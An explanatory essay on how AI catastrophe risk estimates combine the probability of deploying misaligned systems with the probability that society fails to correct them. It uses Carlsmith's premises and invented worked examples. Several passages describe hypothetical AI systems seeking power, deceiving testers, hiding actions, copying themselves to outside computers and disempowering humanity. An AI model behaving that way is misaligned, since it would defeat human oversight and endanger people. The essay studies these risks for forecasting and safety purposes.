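# Double-counting optimism in AI risk estimates: using the same evidence for alignment and for correction

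## The two premises and how an estimate combines them

Researchers who estimate the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence usually break the event into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. The steps vary by author, but they describe much the same scenario. Developers build AI systems that can plan and act on a large scale. At least one is *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its designers did not intend, and someone uses it anyway. The system seeks money, computing power or control of infrastructure, because these help with almost any goal. Nobody stops it in time, and humanity permanently loses control of its future.

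Developers may never release a misaligned AI system, and if they do, society may correct it. We need to define the probability of release and the probability that correction fails before we can judge how much a single piece of good news should lower both.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's review of the philosophical arguments, *Artificial Intelligence*, reports little consensus about how likely such a catastrophe is. A small group of pessimists expects human extinction by default, while other writers doubt that the danger deserves much weight. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that power helps with almost any goal. He argues that none of its leading defences establishes a version strong enough to support the argument for catastrophic risk. A reader persuaded by Thorstad will think a deployed system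 less likely to seek power, but need not change their view of how well society would cope if one did.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gives a probability for each step by which what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware) could cause a catastrophe by 2070. Such systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power, such as scientific research, persuasion or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and have a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would let them do.

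| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing over $1 trillion of damage between them | 65% | 14% |
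| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5 percent. The figures are degrees of belief, and he asks readers to hold them "very lightly". Using low-end values for every premise lowers the total to about 1 percent, and using high-end values raises it to about 40 percent. His central estimate moves between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and the considerations on his mind. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that causes catastrophe by a route outside the six premises. The total excludes scenarios in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people.

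In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10 percent, but he gave no new values for the premises. If premise 1 were certain and nothing else changed, the product would rise only to about 8 percent. Faster AI progress alone therefore doesn't easily explain the revision, and some of the increase probably came from the later premises. We can't tell from the total whether he had become more pessimistic about building safe systems or about stopping unsafe ones.

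The newest figure is vaguer still. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, written as he moved to the AI company and speaking only for himself, Carlsmith (2025) puts a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" on AI destroying the future of the human species. He gives no date and doesn't break the figure into premises. He adds that a year spent working out the most promising plan for aligning very capable systems left him more pessimistic, which points towards the alignment side of the argument but doesn't put a number on it. His later essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also uses percentages, including a 50 percent risk of extinction for a country that builds superintelligence first, but these belong to a toy model of a race between two countries and are not forecasts. The 2021 numbers remain the ones to use for seeing how the parts of an estimate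 fit together, though Carlsmith now thinks their total is too low.

### Conditional probability and the chain rule

Every figure after the first in Carlsmith's list is a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing counting only the cases where something else has happened. P(U|M) means "the probability of U given M".

Suppose that 1,000 drivers set out on a long journey (all the numbers in this example are invented). A hundred of them get a puncture. Of those hundred, 40 have no usable spare wheel and end up stranded. The probability of having no spare, given a puncture, is the share of punctured drivers who lack one:

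P(no spare | puncture) = P(puncture and no spare) / P(puncture) = 0.04 / 0.10 = 0.40

Multiplying both sides by P(puncture) gives the *chain rule*:

P(puncture and no spare) = P(puncture) × P(no spare | puncture) = 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04

Now suppose that someone checks every boot before departure and finds that 250 of the 1,000 cars have no usable spare. Forty drivers end up stranded, although multiplying the two overall rates, 0.10 and 0.25, predicts only 25. Owners who let their tyres wear thin also tend to neglect the spare, so missing spares are more common among the cars that get punctures. The chain rule requires the rate of missing spares among drivers with a puncture, and 25 percent is the rate among all drivers.

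The multiplication rule always holds, whether the two events share a cause or are unrelated, because it restates the definition of conditional probability. It also works starting from either event. If 25 percent of drivers have no spare and 16 percent of those drivers get a puncture, the product is again 4 percent. An estimate that multiplies can therefore go wrong only because of the numbers the estimator puts in.

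The same rule applies with six premises. The probability of premise 5 must be its probability in a world where the first four are true, including the one about a trillion dollars of damage. Such a world is hard to imagine fully, and Carlsmith warns that people may update too little on the earlier premises, which is one part of what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

### Alignment failure and failed correction

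In an appendix, Carlsmith reduces the six premises to three, partly to check whether the number of steps was distorting his answer. He gives a 65 percent chance that APS systems become feasible. If they do, he gives a 35 percent chance that safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. If both hold, he gives a 20 percent chance that deployed dangerous systems disempower humanity on a scale that amounts to existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6 percent, which he again reports as about 5 percent.

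The 35 percent is lower than the long version's 40 percent because it covers more worlds. The 40 percent applied only to worlds with strong incentives to build APS systems. The short version drops the premise about incentives, so its figure also covers worlds without them, where Carlsmith expects dangerous systems to look less attractive. On his numbers, 80 percent of worlds have strong incentives and a 40 percent chance of the problem, so the remaining 20 percent must have a chance of about 15 percent for the average to be 35 percent.

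The short version has two factors that roughly match the two places where optimism can enter an estimate. They need names and exact definitions.

**Alignment failure (M)** means that someone builds and deploys an AI system that would seek power in harmful, unintended ways in the situations it actually meets in use. This follows Carlsmith's notion of *practical* alignment, under which a system counts as aligned if it never seeks power improperly on the inputs it actually receives, even if some far-fetched input would have made it do so.

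**Failed correction (U)**: society would not detect and reverse such a failure before it became irreversible, were one to occur.

M is an event, while U is a standing weakness, like the missing spare wheel. A society can have this weakness for decades without suffering the failure that would expose it. In the example, the 210 drivers with no spare and no puncture were as badly prepared as the stranded drivers, but luckier.

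U describes a standing weakness because, if it were worded as "society fails to correct the misaligned system", it could be true only where a misaligned system exists, and so would already contain M. For the drivers, that would be like replacing "has no spare" with "is stranded". Multiplying the 4 percent probability of being stranded by the 10 percent chance of a puncture gives 0.4 percent, a tenth of the true figure, because the puncture is counted twice. The standing-weakness wording also gives U a probability in worlds where no alignment failure occurs, so evidence can bear on U before there is anything to correct. Just as an inspector can look in the boot before the journey, an observer can ask today whether governments have the legal power to order a model's withdrawal, or whether companies would notice a model copying itself to outside computers.

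The drawback is that judging U in a world that never deploys a misaligned system requires imagining a failure that world might have produced and asking how its institutions would have handled it. Two careful people can imagine different failures and so disagree about U. P(U|M), the quantity that enters the estimate, is less affected by this disagreement, because it concerns only worlds where the failure actually happens.

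With A for the arrival of sufficiently advanced AI, the short version becomes:

P(catastrophe) ≈ P(A) × P(M|A) × P(U|A and M) = 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

The two premises match Carlsmith's wording closely but not exactly. His 35 percent concerns how hard safe systems are to build and how tempting unsafe ones look, while releasing an unsafe system falls under his 20 percent. The 20 percent also includes his small doubt about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe. His companion version, phrased in hopeful terms, gives an 80 percent chance that deployed misaligned systems do *not* disempower humanity at that scale, which is a lot of confidence in what happens after things have started to go wrong.

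### Where the line falls

Deployment separates the two premises. Carlsmith defines it as the point where a system leaves development and testing for a position of real-world influence. If testers find a dangerous tendency and the developer retrains or scraps the model, M does not happen. If the tendency is discovered after release and the developer withdraws the model, M has happened and society has corrected it. The engineers may do much the same work in both cases, but their success counts toward a different factor of the estimate in each.

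Carlsmith uses "correction" more loosely, for any case where people notice a system seeking power in unintended ways and prevent it. His easy example is a lab that sees a model try to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. If the model was still being tested, that catch counts towards avoiding M in this report. His hard example is a system that has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world, and dealing with that is correction under either definition.

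Carlsmith treats deployment as a single point for simplicity, but acknowledges that real releases are less clear-cut. OpenAI gave its language model GPT-3 first to a limited group and then to a wider public, through an interface that the company still controlled. A flaw that appears among the first few users counts as appearing after deployment, though only just. A system can also break out of its test environment and gain influence outside without anyone releasing it. Carlsmith calls this "unintentional deployment", and it makes sense to count it fully as deployment, since the rest of the argument depends on whether the system can affect the world.

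The line between prevention and correction also depends on which system is being considered. When a company recalls a flawed model and uses what it learned to build a safer successor, the recall is correction for the old model and prevention for the new one. An estimator has to decide which generation of systems M refers to before classifying this evidence, and most double-counting starts with cases like this one.

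Carlsmith's fourth premise combines misalignment with a partial failure of correction. It requires deployed systems to seek power in unintended ways, which is slightly stronger than M. It also requires more than $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and damage seldom gets that high unless people have already failed to contain it. Suppose a misaligned system causes $300 billion of damage before governments shut it down. M is true and correction has worked, but premise 4 is false. Carlsmith's 65 percent for premise 4 therefore combines the chance that a dangerous system acts with the chance that the early response is too weak.

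To get P(M) and P(U|M) from the long version, an analyst must therefore assign premise 4 to either alignment or correction, and the choice changes both numbers. With premise 4 under alignment, the chance of alignment failure by 2070 is 13.5 percent and the chance of failed correction given that failure is 38 percent. With premise 4 under correction, the figures are 20.8 and 24.7 percent. Both pairs multiply to 5.1 percent, but mixing them gives a different result. Combining 20.8 with 38 percent omits premise 4 and gives 7.9 percent, while combining 13.5 with 24.7 percent counts it twice and gives 3.3 percent. Two analysts who quote different chances of failed correction may therefore differ only in where they put premise 4.

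## What double-counting optimism is

Counting premise 4 under both alignment and correction is a mistake that anyone can find by listing the premises in two columns. An optimistic expectation that is counted twice is harder to find, because it is seldom listed as a separate premise. Suppose an estimator expects AI systems to fail visibly while they are still weak. The estimator lowers the chance of alignment failure, because developers will repair the faults they see, and then lowers the chance of failed correction, because governments will already be alert. Both reductions can be right, but the product of the two probabilities will be too low if the estimator lowers the chance of failed correction too far. The chain rule lets us work out how large that reduction should be.

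### The definition

Let E stand for the evidence an estimator has, hopeful facts included. With E written in, the chain rule becomes:

P(M and U | E) = P(M|E) × P(U|M,E)

The comma in P(U|M,E) means "and", so the term is the chance that correction fails among worlds that fit the evidence and in which alignment has failed. E belongs in both factors, because an estimator who left it out of one would be ignoring something they know.

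**Double-counting optimism** is the error of using hopeful evidence to lower the chance of alignment failure and then judging the chance of failed correction as if that failure had not happened. If E is the evidence, M is alignment failure, and U is failed correction, the estimator computes P(M|E) × P(U|E) instead of P(M|E) × P(U|M,E). E belongs in both terms, and the error is leaving out M in the second. The estimate therefore gives a safeguard that has already failed once the same chance of working as before it failed.

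The mistake matters when alignment failure would be a sign that correction is also weaker than it seemed. The same kind of dependence is why using the drivers' overall rates gave a prediction of 25 stranded people instead of 40. If alignment failure carried no information about correction, P(U|E) and P(U|M,E) would be equal and the shortcut would cause no error.

In *AI Survival Stories* (2026), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne list four ways humanity might survive: scientists never manage to build extremely powerful AI, governments ban it, the systems' goals keep them from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. They apply the correct rule by estimating how likely each one is to work if all the earlier ones have failed. They compare this to a castaway who might get a boat from either of two companies. To work out the chance of rescue, the castaway needs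 to know how likely the second company is to send a boat if the first doesn't. If a storm kept the first boat in port, the second probably stayed in port too, so the second company's usual record would overstate the chance that its boat will come.

One of the paper's illustrative characters, a moderate optimist, gives each of the four a 50 percent chance of working and arrives at a 6.25 percent chance of destruction. The calculation alone can't show whether the optimist has followed the rule. Giving detection and disabling 50 percent because it seems about even in general is double-counting, but giving it 50 percent after supposing that alignment has already failed is not.

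The error can be very large. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. If the safeguards always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, and nine of them add nothing. The paper is about techniques for aligning AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to a laboratory technique combined with a government response.

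### A worked example with early warnings

The numbers in this example are invented. Let **W** mean that early warnings appear and people act on them, and suppose P(W) = 0.6. If W holds, alignment fails with probability 0.1 and correction fails with probability 0.2. If W does not hold, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8. Suppose also that W is the only link between the two failures, so that once we know whether W holds, learning that alignment has failed does not change the probability that correction fails.

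The table sorts 1,000 equally likely worlds on these assumptions.

| Worlds in which... | W holds | W does not hold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| anything may happen | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| alignment fails (M) | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| correction would fail (U) | 120 | 320 | 440 |
| both happen (M and U) | 12 | 192 | 204 |

Alignment fails in 300 worlds, so P(M) = 0.30. Early warnings worked in only 60 of those 300, so P(W|M) = 0.2, although P(W) across all worlds is 0.6. Most worlds in which someone has deployed a misaligned system are worlds where the warnings never came or nobody acted on them. The chance of failed correction has to reflect that:

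P(U|M) = 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68

The joint risk is 0.30 × 0.68 = 0.204, which matches the 204 worlds in the table.

An estimator who double-counts keeps P(W) at 0.6 when estimating the chance that correction fails. That gives 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, and a joint risk of 0.30 × 0.44 = 0.132. This estimate is about a third too low because it omits 72 of the 204 catastrophic worlds.

We can get the missing 72 worlds directly. For a single shared cause like W, the shortfall is:

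P(W) × (1 − P(W)) × [P(M|not W) − P(M|W)] × [P(U|not W) − P(U|W)]

Here that is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.072. The product of the first two terms measures how unsure the estimator is about W, and it is zero if the estimator is certain that W is true or certain that it is false. The bracketed terms measure how much W changes the probability of each premise. If W affected alignment but not correction, the last bracket would be zero and there would be no error. Double-counting optimism therefore requires a shared cause that the estimator is unsure about.

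Starting with correction gives the same product. P(U) is 0.44, and alignment fails in 204 of those 440 worlds, so P(M|U) is about 0.46. The hope about warnings counts fully toward whichever premise the estimator takes first, and less toward the other.

In the table, P(W|M) comes from a division. Real estimators have to imagine the failure and judge how much it should change their minds, and people do this badly. The essay *multiple stage fallacy*, about an error named by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses a forecast from August 2015 as an example. The statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 percent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 percent chance overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures for the last two would have left him with at most a 25 percent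 chance, while prediction markets gave him 75. Each stage Trump passed was evidence that he was stronger than Silver had thought, but it's hard to revise an estimate far enough for a surprise that hasn't happened yet. An estimator who has to imagine a misaligned system getting past its testers will likewise tend to keep too much faith in the people who would have to stop it afterwards.

People can know this rule and still break it. The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to reach a 2.6 percent chance of extinction from misaligned AI, and answered the obvious objection in advance: "I'm explicitly conditioning on the failure of the other stages." Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that telling yourself this doesn't mean you have avoided the error. The blogger's statement shows that he meant to estimate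 conditional probabilities, but not that the numbers he wrote down are conditional.

### When one fact may lower both numbers

Now suppose that over a year, several companies publish accounts of contained failures and how they repaired them, and the estimator raises P(W) from 0.4 to 0.6 in response. As a result, P(M) falls from 0.40 to 0.30, P(U|M) from 0.74 to 0.68, and the joint risk from 0.296 to 0.204. The estimator has made no error in letting the same evidence lower both factors.

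The evidence lowers the chance of alignment failure by a quarter, but it lowers the chance that correction then fails by only about a twelfth. The second drop is smaller because the evidence makes W 20 percentage points more likely across all worlds but only 10 points more likely, from 0.1 to 0.2, in worlds where alignment fails. An estimator who overlooks this would use the drop across all worlds, from 0.56 to 0.44, and subtract 12 points from the chance of failed correction when the evidence supports subtracting only 6.

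An estimator can also be too careful about double-counting. If they decide that the good news has already been counted toward alignment and leave P(U|M) at 0.74, they get 0.30 × 0.74 = 0.222, which is too high.

The same pattern arises in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) discusses these arguments and the objections that could defeat them. One evaluation may bear on two objections, and one objection may be more likely to hold if another does. Both can be true of alignment failure and failed correction, because a test result can inform estimates of each, and alignment failure makes failed correction more probable.

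The next table repeats the calculation for other values of P(W), with the rest of the example unchanged.

| P(W) | P(M) | P(U\|M) | Correct joint risk | Double-counted risk | Too low by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.296 | 0.224 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.204 | 0.132 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.112 | 0.064 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.066 | 0.039 | 41% |
| 0.99 | 0.105 | 0.23 | 0.025 | 0.022 | 12% |

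Relative to the risk, the error is largest for people who are fairly hopeful but not certain. At P(W) = 0.8, warnings worked in only 40 percent of the worlds where alignment fails, but the double-counter still uses 80 percent. At 0.99, there is so little doubt to begin with that learning alignment failed lowers the probability only slightly.

In this example, good news always lowers both factors. Other evidence can lower the chance of alignment failure while raising the chance that correction fails if alignment does. This selection effect occurs because the evidence rules out the failures that would have been easiest to correct.

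### Observations, mechanisms and predictions

People use "early warnings" to mean an observation, a mechanism or a prediction, and double-counting often starts when an estimator shifts from one meaning to another.

An *observation* is an event that someone has seen, such as testers catching a model lying about what it did. A *mechanism* is a way such an event could reduce the risk, for example by leading engineers to retrain the model or a regulator to order its withdrawal. A *prediction* is the claim that the mechanism will work next time, on a more capable system and before it's too late.

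Someone can hold the prediction without having observed any examples. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if AI progress is gradual, people should notice a serious problem with AI goals well before it becomes catastrophic, and presumably won't press on with systems that keep failing. Garfinkel based his prediction on a plausible mechanism and acknowledged, "We don't have examples of this so far".

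Carlsmith calls contained failures of this sort warning shots. He expects some, but thinks it is too optimistic to rely on them to prompt an adequate response, because some repairs only hide the fault. If engineers penalise a model for lying, for example, they may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems are also better at foreseeing which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings may become rarer while the underlying problem remains. And some companies or governments may go ahead even when everyone understands the danger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s. Despite good observations, governments did not respond in time, and emissions remain a problem decades later.

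The observation belongs in E and stays true in every world the estimator considers, including those where alignment fails. The mechanism counts towards P(M) or P(U|M), depending on whether it acts before or after deployment. The prediction is only probable, and alignment failure is evidence against it.

The most extreme form of double-counting treats a prediction as an observation. In the running example, W is a prediction, and alignment failure reduces its probability from 0.6 to 0.2. An estimator who treats "we will get warnings and act on them" as something they already know will multiply 0.1 by 0.2 and report a risk of 0.02. The correct figure is 0.204, about ten times as high. The estimator multiplied correctly but treated a forecast as evidence, so nothing that happens later can count against it.

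People can make the same mistake about institutions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, consider the reply that institutions will adapt to AI as they adapted to aviation, nuclear energy and medicine. They accept this history as evidence that improvement is possible, but not that safeguards will be adequate in a particular case. They also distinguish the compliance a rule is meant to produce from the compliance that actually occurs. We can observe that a law has passed, but we are predicting that companies will obey it, and a misaligned system in use is a reason to doubt that they did.

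### Overconfidence and separate good news

Double-counting can look like ordinary overconfidence because both produce risk estimates that are too low. Suppose the evidence supports P(W) = 0.6, which gives a correct risk of 0.204. One estimator is overconfident and puts P(W) at 0.9, but conditions correctly and gets 0.066. Another puts P(W) at 0.6 but double-counts and gets 0.132. The overconfident estimator is further off and needs better information about how often people act on warnings. The double-counter already has the right P(W) and could correct the estimate without new information.

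The final number doesn't show whether someone has made a mistake, or which one. A pessimist who puts P(W) at 0.4 and then double-counts gets 0.224, which is close to the correct answer because one error raises the estimate and the other lowers it.

Two separate pieces of good news can both count in full. Suppose P(W) is still 0.6 and the estimator learns that governments have built a tested system for shutting down data centres in an emergency. Suppose the system halves the chance of failed correction whether or not early warnings work, from 0.2 to 0.1 if they do and from 0.8 to 0.4 if they don't. P(M) stays at 0.30, P(U|M) falls from 0.68 to 0.34, and the joint risk falls from 0.204 to 0.102. The joint risk also halves because the shutdown system doesn't depend on the warnings that failed. If researchers then found a training method that halved the chance of alignment failure whether or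 not early warnings work, the risk would halve again, to 0.051.

Reasons for optimism can be less independent than they sound. "Developers will learn from small failures" seems to be about engineering, and "the public will wake up after small failures" seems to be about politics, but both depend on small failures happening where people can see them. If the failures stay hidden, neither can happen. A single event can also be counted twice. A company's account of a repair and a minister's speech praising it may look like two encouraging signs, one technical and one political, when there has only been one repair.

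Sienicki and Sienicki make a related point about safeguards. They distinguish preventing a catastrophe from preserving or recovering what matters once one has begun, but add that this "does not imply independent causes", since the same institutions and infrastructure may support both. Two separate factors in an estimate can therefore depend on the same facts.

### One report about engineers and regulators

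The definition should also settle cases where good news about both premises arrives together. Imagine a report, again with invented details and numbers, that testers at an AI company found a new model hiding some of its actions. Engineers traced the cause, retrained the model and confirmed that the behaviour had stopped. The company notified the national regulator, which within a week ordered every other developer to run the same test before releasing a model, and they did.

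This report can count towards both alignment and correction without being double-counted, because it contains an observation about engineers and another about a regulator, and neither follows from the other. The definition doesn't depend on the number of documents, so it doesn't force a choice between the two uses, as a rule of "never use the same evidence twice" would. Sienicki and Sienicki note that evaluators may correctly identify a danger while those in charge of deployment fail to act on it. If the report had ended with the engineers' repair, we would have learned little about the regulator from it.

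The regulator's order also reduces the risk of alignment failure, since it makes other companies less likely to release a dangerous model. M depends on more than technical difficulty. In an exchange published as *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Carlsmith suggests that catastrophe might also come in cases where alignment is easy "but we mess up anyway". Suppose the repair and the order together lower P(M) from 0.30 to 0.20.

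The difficult part is correction, which requires someone to notice the problem after release and the regulator to act in time. Before the report, the estimator thought the regulator would act in time in 50 percent of the cases it heard about, and the report raises this estimate to 90 percent. The estimator also believes people notice 80 percent of serious faults in AI products. Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 gives a 72 percent chance of correction, so the chance of failed correction is 28 percent and the joint risk is 0.20 × 0.28 = 0.056.

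That is double-counting, because the 80 percent figure describes faults in general, while the faults that matter here have already escaped the company's testers. Suppose people notice only 40 percent of those after release. The chance of correction is then 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, the chance of failed correction is 0.64, and the joint risk is 0.128.

The 90 percent also needs checking. If a misaligned system is in use despite the regulator's order, probably either the test missed the problem or a company ignored the order. A missed problem is little evidence about the regulator, but a company that ignored one order may well ignore the next. If the estimator therefore lowers the 90 percent to 75, the chance of failed correction becomes 1 − 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.70, and the joint risk becomes 0.14.

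An estimator who used the report only for alignment would keep the old figures for correction, a 40 percent chance that people notice a fault and a 50 percent chance that they then act in time, and would report 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. The regulator's speed is evidence about correction, and it justifies lowering the estimate to 0.14. Lowering it to 0.056 would be justified only if people were as good at noticing the faults that fooled the testers as they are at noticing faults in general, and nothing in the report supports that.

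## What double-counting pessimism is

In the example about the engineers and the regulator, the estimator was right to raise the chance of failed correction from 0.28 to 0.70. Suppose the estimator then raises it again, to 0.80, because faults that fool testers are hard to notice. The second increase is a mistake, since the 0.70 already accounts for that difficulty.

**Double-counting pessimism** is the error of raising P(U|M), the estimated chance that correction fails if alignment has failed, for a reason the estimate already includes. It counts twice what we would learn about correction from an alignment failure, which double-counting optimism leaves out.

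### Counting a cause that is already in the number

Race pressure is the push to release AI systems before rivals do. It makes alignment failure more likely, because hurried developers test less, and it makes correction harder, because developers are reluctant to withdraw a useful model while competitors keep theirs, so it belongs in both factors. But conditioning on alignment failure already brings race pressure into P(U|M), because fierce races are more common among worlds where alignment fails than among all worlds.

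In the running example, suppose a fierce race always stops people from acting on warnings and nothing else does, so W is false exactly when there is a race. The race then has a probability of 0.4, or odds of 2 to 3. Alignment fails with probability 0.6 in a race and 0.1 without one, so failure is six times as probable in a race. Multiplying the odds by this *likelihood ratio* gives 12 to 3, so the probability of a race given that alignment failed is 0.8. The correct P(U|M) of 0.68 already accounts for this increase from 0.4 to 0.8.

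An estimator who now brings up the race as a further consideration in effect multiplies the odds by six again. The odds become 24 to 1, the probability of a race becomes 0.96, and the chance of failed correction becomes 0.04 × 0.2 + 0.96 × 0.8 = 0.776. The joint risk is then 0.233 instead of the correct 0.204.

That estimate is only 14 percent too high, because the estimator already thought a race fairly likely and the probability could not rise much further. The error is larger for someone who began by thinking a race improbable. If the probability of a race starts at 0.1, alignment failure properly raises it to 0.4, and counting the same evidence again raises it to 0.8. The second count raises the joint risk from 0.066 to 0.102, which is more than 50 percent too high.

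Few people would multiply the odds twice on paper, but it is easier to do in an argument spread over several pages. For example, a writer might say that competition will lead companies to release unsafe systems, judge how likely society would be to cope with the result, and later add that competition will also make governments slow to act. Each statement may be true, but the point about governments justifies a higher risk estimate only if the writer overlooked it when judging how society would cope.

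Forecasters can make the same mistake with deception by AI systems. Carlsmith points out that a system that deceived its trainers before release will probably keep deceiving people afterwards, so an estimate of P(U|M) has to allow for this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that companies have deployed misaligned systems in 100 cases. In 60 of them the system deceived its testers, and in the other 40 the company knew about the problem and released the system anyway. Correction fails in 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40, so P(U|M) is 55 percent. A forecaster who then adds 15 points because deceptive systems are hard to catch is counting deception twice, since 45 of the 55 failures already involve deceptive systems.

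Research on deception could still change the answer. If experiments showed that deceptive systems escape correction in 54 of the 60 cases, P(U|M) would rise from 55 to 64 percent, because the earlier estimate had understated how often these systems escape.

### Adding "correlation" to a conditional probability

Many forecasters know that the steps of an AI risk estimate are correlated and that people tend to forget this. A careful forecaster may therefore adjust for the correlation twice. In the running example, the forecaster works out P(U|M) = 0.68, which already accounts for the correlation, then remembers that alignment failure and failed correction go together and raises the figure to 0.85 to be safe. The joint risk becomes 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.255 instead of 0.204, which is 25% too high.

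In this example, the correlation raises the probability of U from P(U) = 0.44 to P(U|M) = 0.68. A forecaster who starts from 0.44 needs to make this correction, but 0.68 already includes it. Applying the correction again would multiply 0.68 by the same factor of about 1.55, giving an impossible probability of 1.05.

Even P(U|M) = 0.85 is impossible under the example's assumptions. Correction fails with probability 0.8 when warnings don't work and 0.2 when they do, and P(U|M) is a weighted average of the two, so it can't exceed 0.8. A forecaster who believes 0.85 must think that something besides W connects alignment failure with failed correction. Such a link is quite possible in the real world, but the forecaster should be able to say what it is.

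Nuclear engineers have dealt with this problem for decades. A power plant has several pumps for the same job so that it stays safe if one fails, but a single cause may disable them all. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) advises analysts to model specific shared causes explicitly where they can, then use a general common-cause term for dependencies whose mechanisms the model leaves out. It says that analysts must know which dependencies the model already contains "to avoid possible omissions and/or double counting".

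Its example is the Surry nuclear plant in the United States. Analysts found that steam could disable all three lines of the plant's auxiliary water supply, even though one pump ran on a turbine and the other two on electric motors. They modeled this as a separate term. If they had also added a general allowance for shared failures, based on records that included pumps disabled by steam, they would have counted those failures twice. But leaving out the allowance would have meant assuming that steam was the only thing that could make the pumps fail together.

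An AI forecaster can do the same. After accounting for race pressure in P(U|M), the forecaster may still raise the figure a little for shared causes that nobody has thought of. The increase should reflect how much the listed causes probably leave out. Raising the figure because the two failures are correlated in general would count race pressure twice.

Someone else's number is harder to judge, because forecasters can believe they have conditioned when they haven't. Suppose a forecaster publishes 0.44 as the chance that correction fails given that alignment has failed. A reader thinks the forecaster is equally likely to have conditioned properly or to have written down the general rate, in which case the right figure would be 0.68. The reader can reasonably use the midpoint, 0.56. The increase of 0.12 allows for a suspected mistake, and it should shrink if the forecaster explains how they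 got the number.

Carlsmith explains that once he assumes the premises about incentives and difficulty, the probability of very damaging failures after release "goes up a lot". A critic who thinks it should go up further has to argue that Carlsmith underestimated the effect. Pointing out that the premises are correlated isn't enough, because he has already allowed for the correlation.

### Hard problems that people can see

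Pessimists sometimes treat "alignment is hard" as a reason to raise both the chance that alignment fails and the chance that correction fails. It clearly raises the first, but its effect on the second depends on what makes alignment hard. Some problems cause early, visible failures, which give engineers something to study and governments a reason to act. Others stay hidden until the system is powerful.

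Carlsmith describes how visible failures can help. He thinks that people may well contain a series of increasingly serious incidents, and that the worst could bring recalls, new laws, international agreements or even worldwide bans on some systems. He mentions that nuclear accidents contributed to a large fall in the use of nuclear power in countries like the United States, a reaction he thinks may have done more harm than good. The accidents made the public trust nuclear power less, which made restrictions easier to impose.

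*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers what happens when people combine many pieces of research into one judgement about whether an AI system is safe. Each paper may be correct, but many may depend on the same assumption about how AI agents behave. If that assumption is wrong, the chance that the system is scheming, or secretly working against its developers, is much higher than the combined evidence suggests. Nobody notices because no single paper contains the error. A regulator who relied on the same judgement would have little reason to look for trouble after release.

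In an example with invented numbers, alignment is easy in half of possible worlds, hard but visible in 30 percent, and hard and hidden in 20 percent.

| World | Chance of this world | P(M) | P(U\|M) | Joint risk | Joint risk if every hard world gets 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Hard and visible | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.018 | 0.072 |
| Hard and hidden | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.128 | 0.128 |
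| All worlds | 1.0 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.151 | 0.205 |

The correct joint risk is 0.151. A pessimist who thinks that correction fails 80 percent of the time whenever alignment is hard gets 0.205, about a third too high. All of the excess comes from the visible worlds, where the pessimist has used the 80 percent failure rate that applies only to the hidden ones.

Suppose the estimator learns that alignment is hard, but not in which way. P(M) rises from 0.275 to 0.50. P(U|M) rises only from 0.55 to 0.58, because most of the worlds where alignment fails were already hard and hidden. The joint risk becomes 0.29. A pessimist who raises P(U|M) to 0.8 would report 0.40.

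If the estimator instead learns that alignment is hard and that the difficulty is visible, P(M) rises slightly, to 0.30, while P(U|M) drops to 0.2. The joint risk falls to 0.06, less than half of what it was. Evidence that a problem is harder than expected can therefore lower the overall risk estimate if it also shows that people will see the problem coming. Sienicki and Sienicki make the general point that evidence for one step "does not automatically support the entire pathway".

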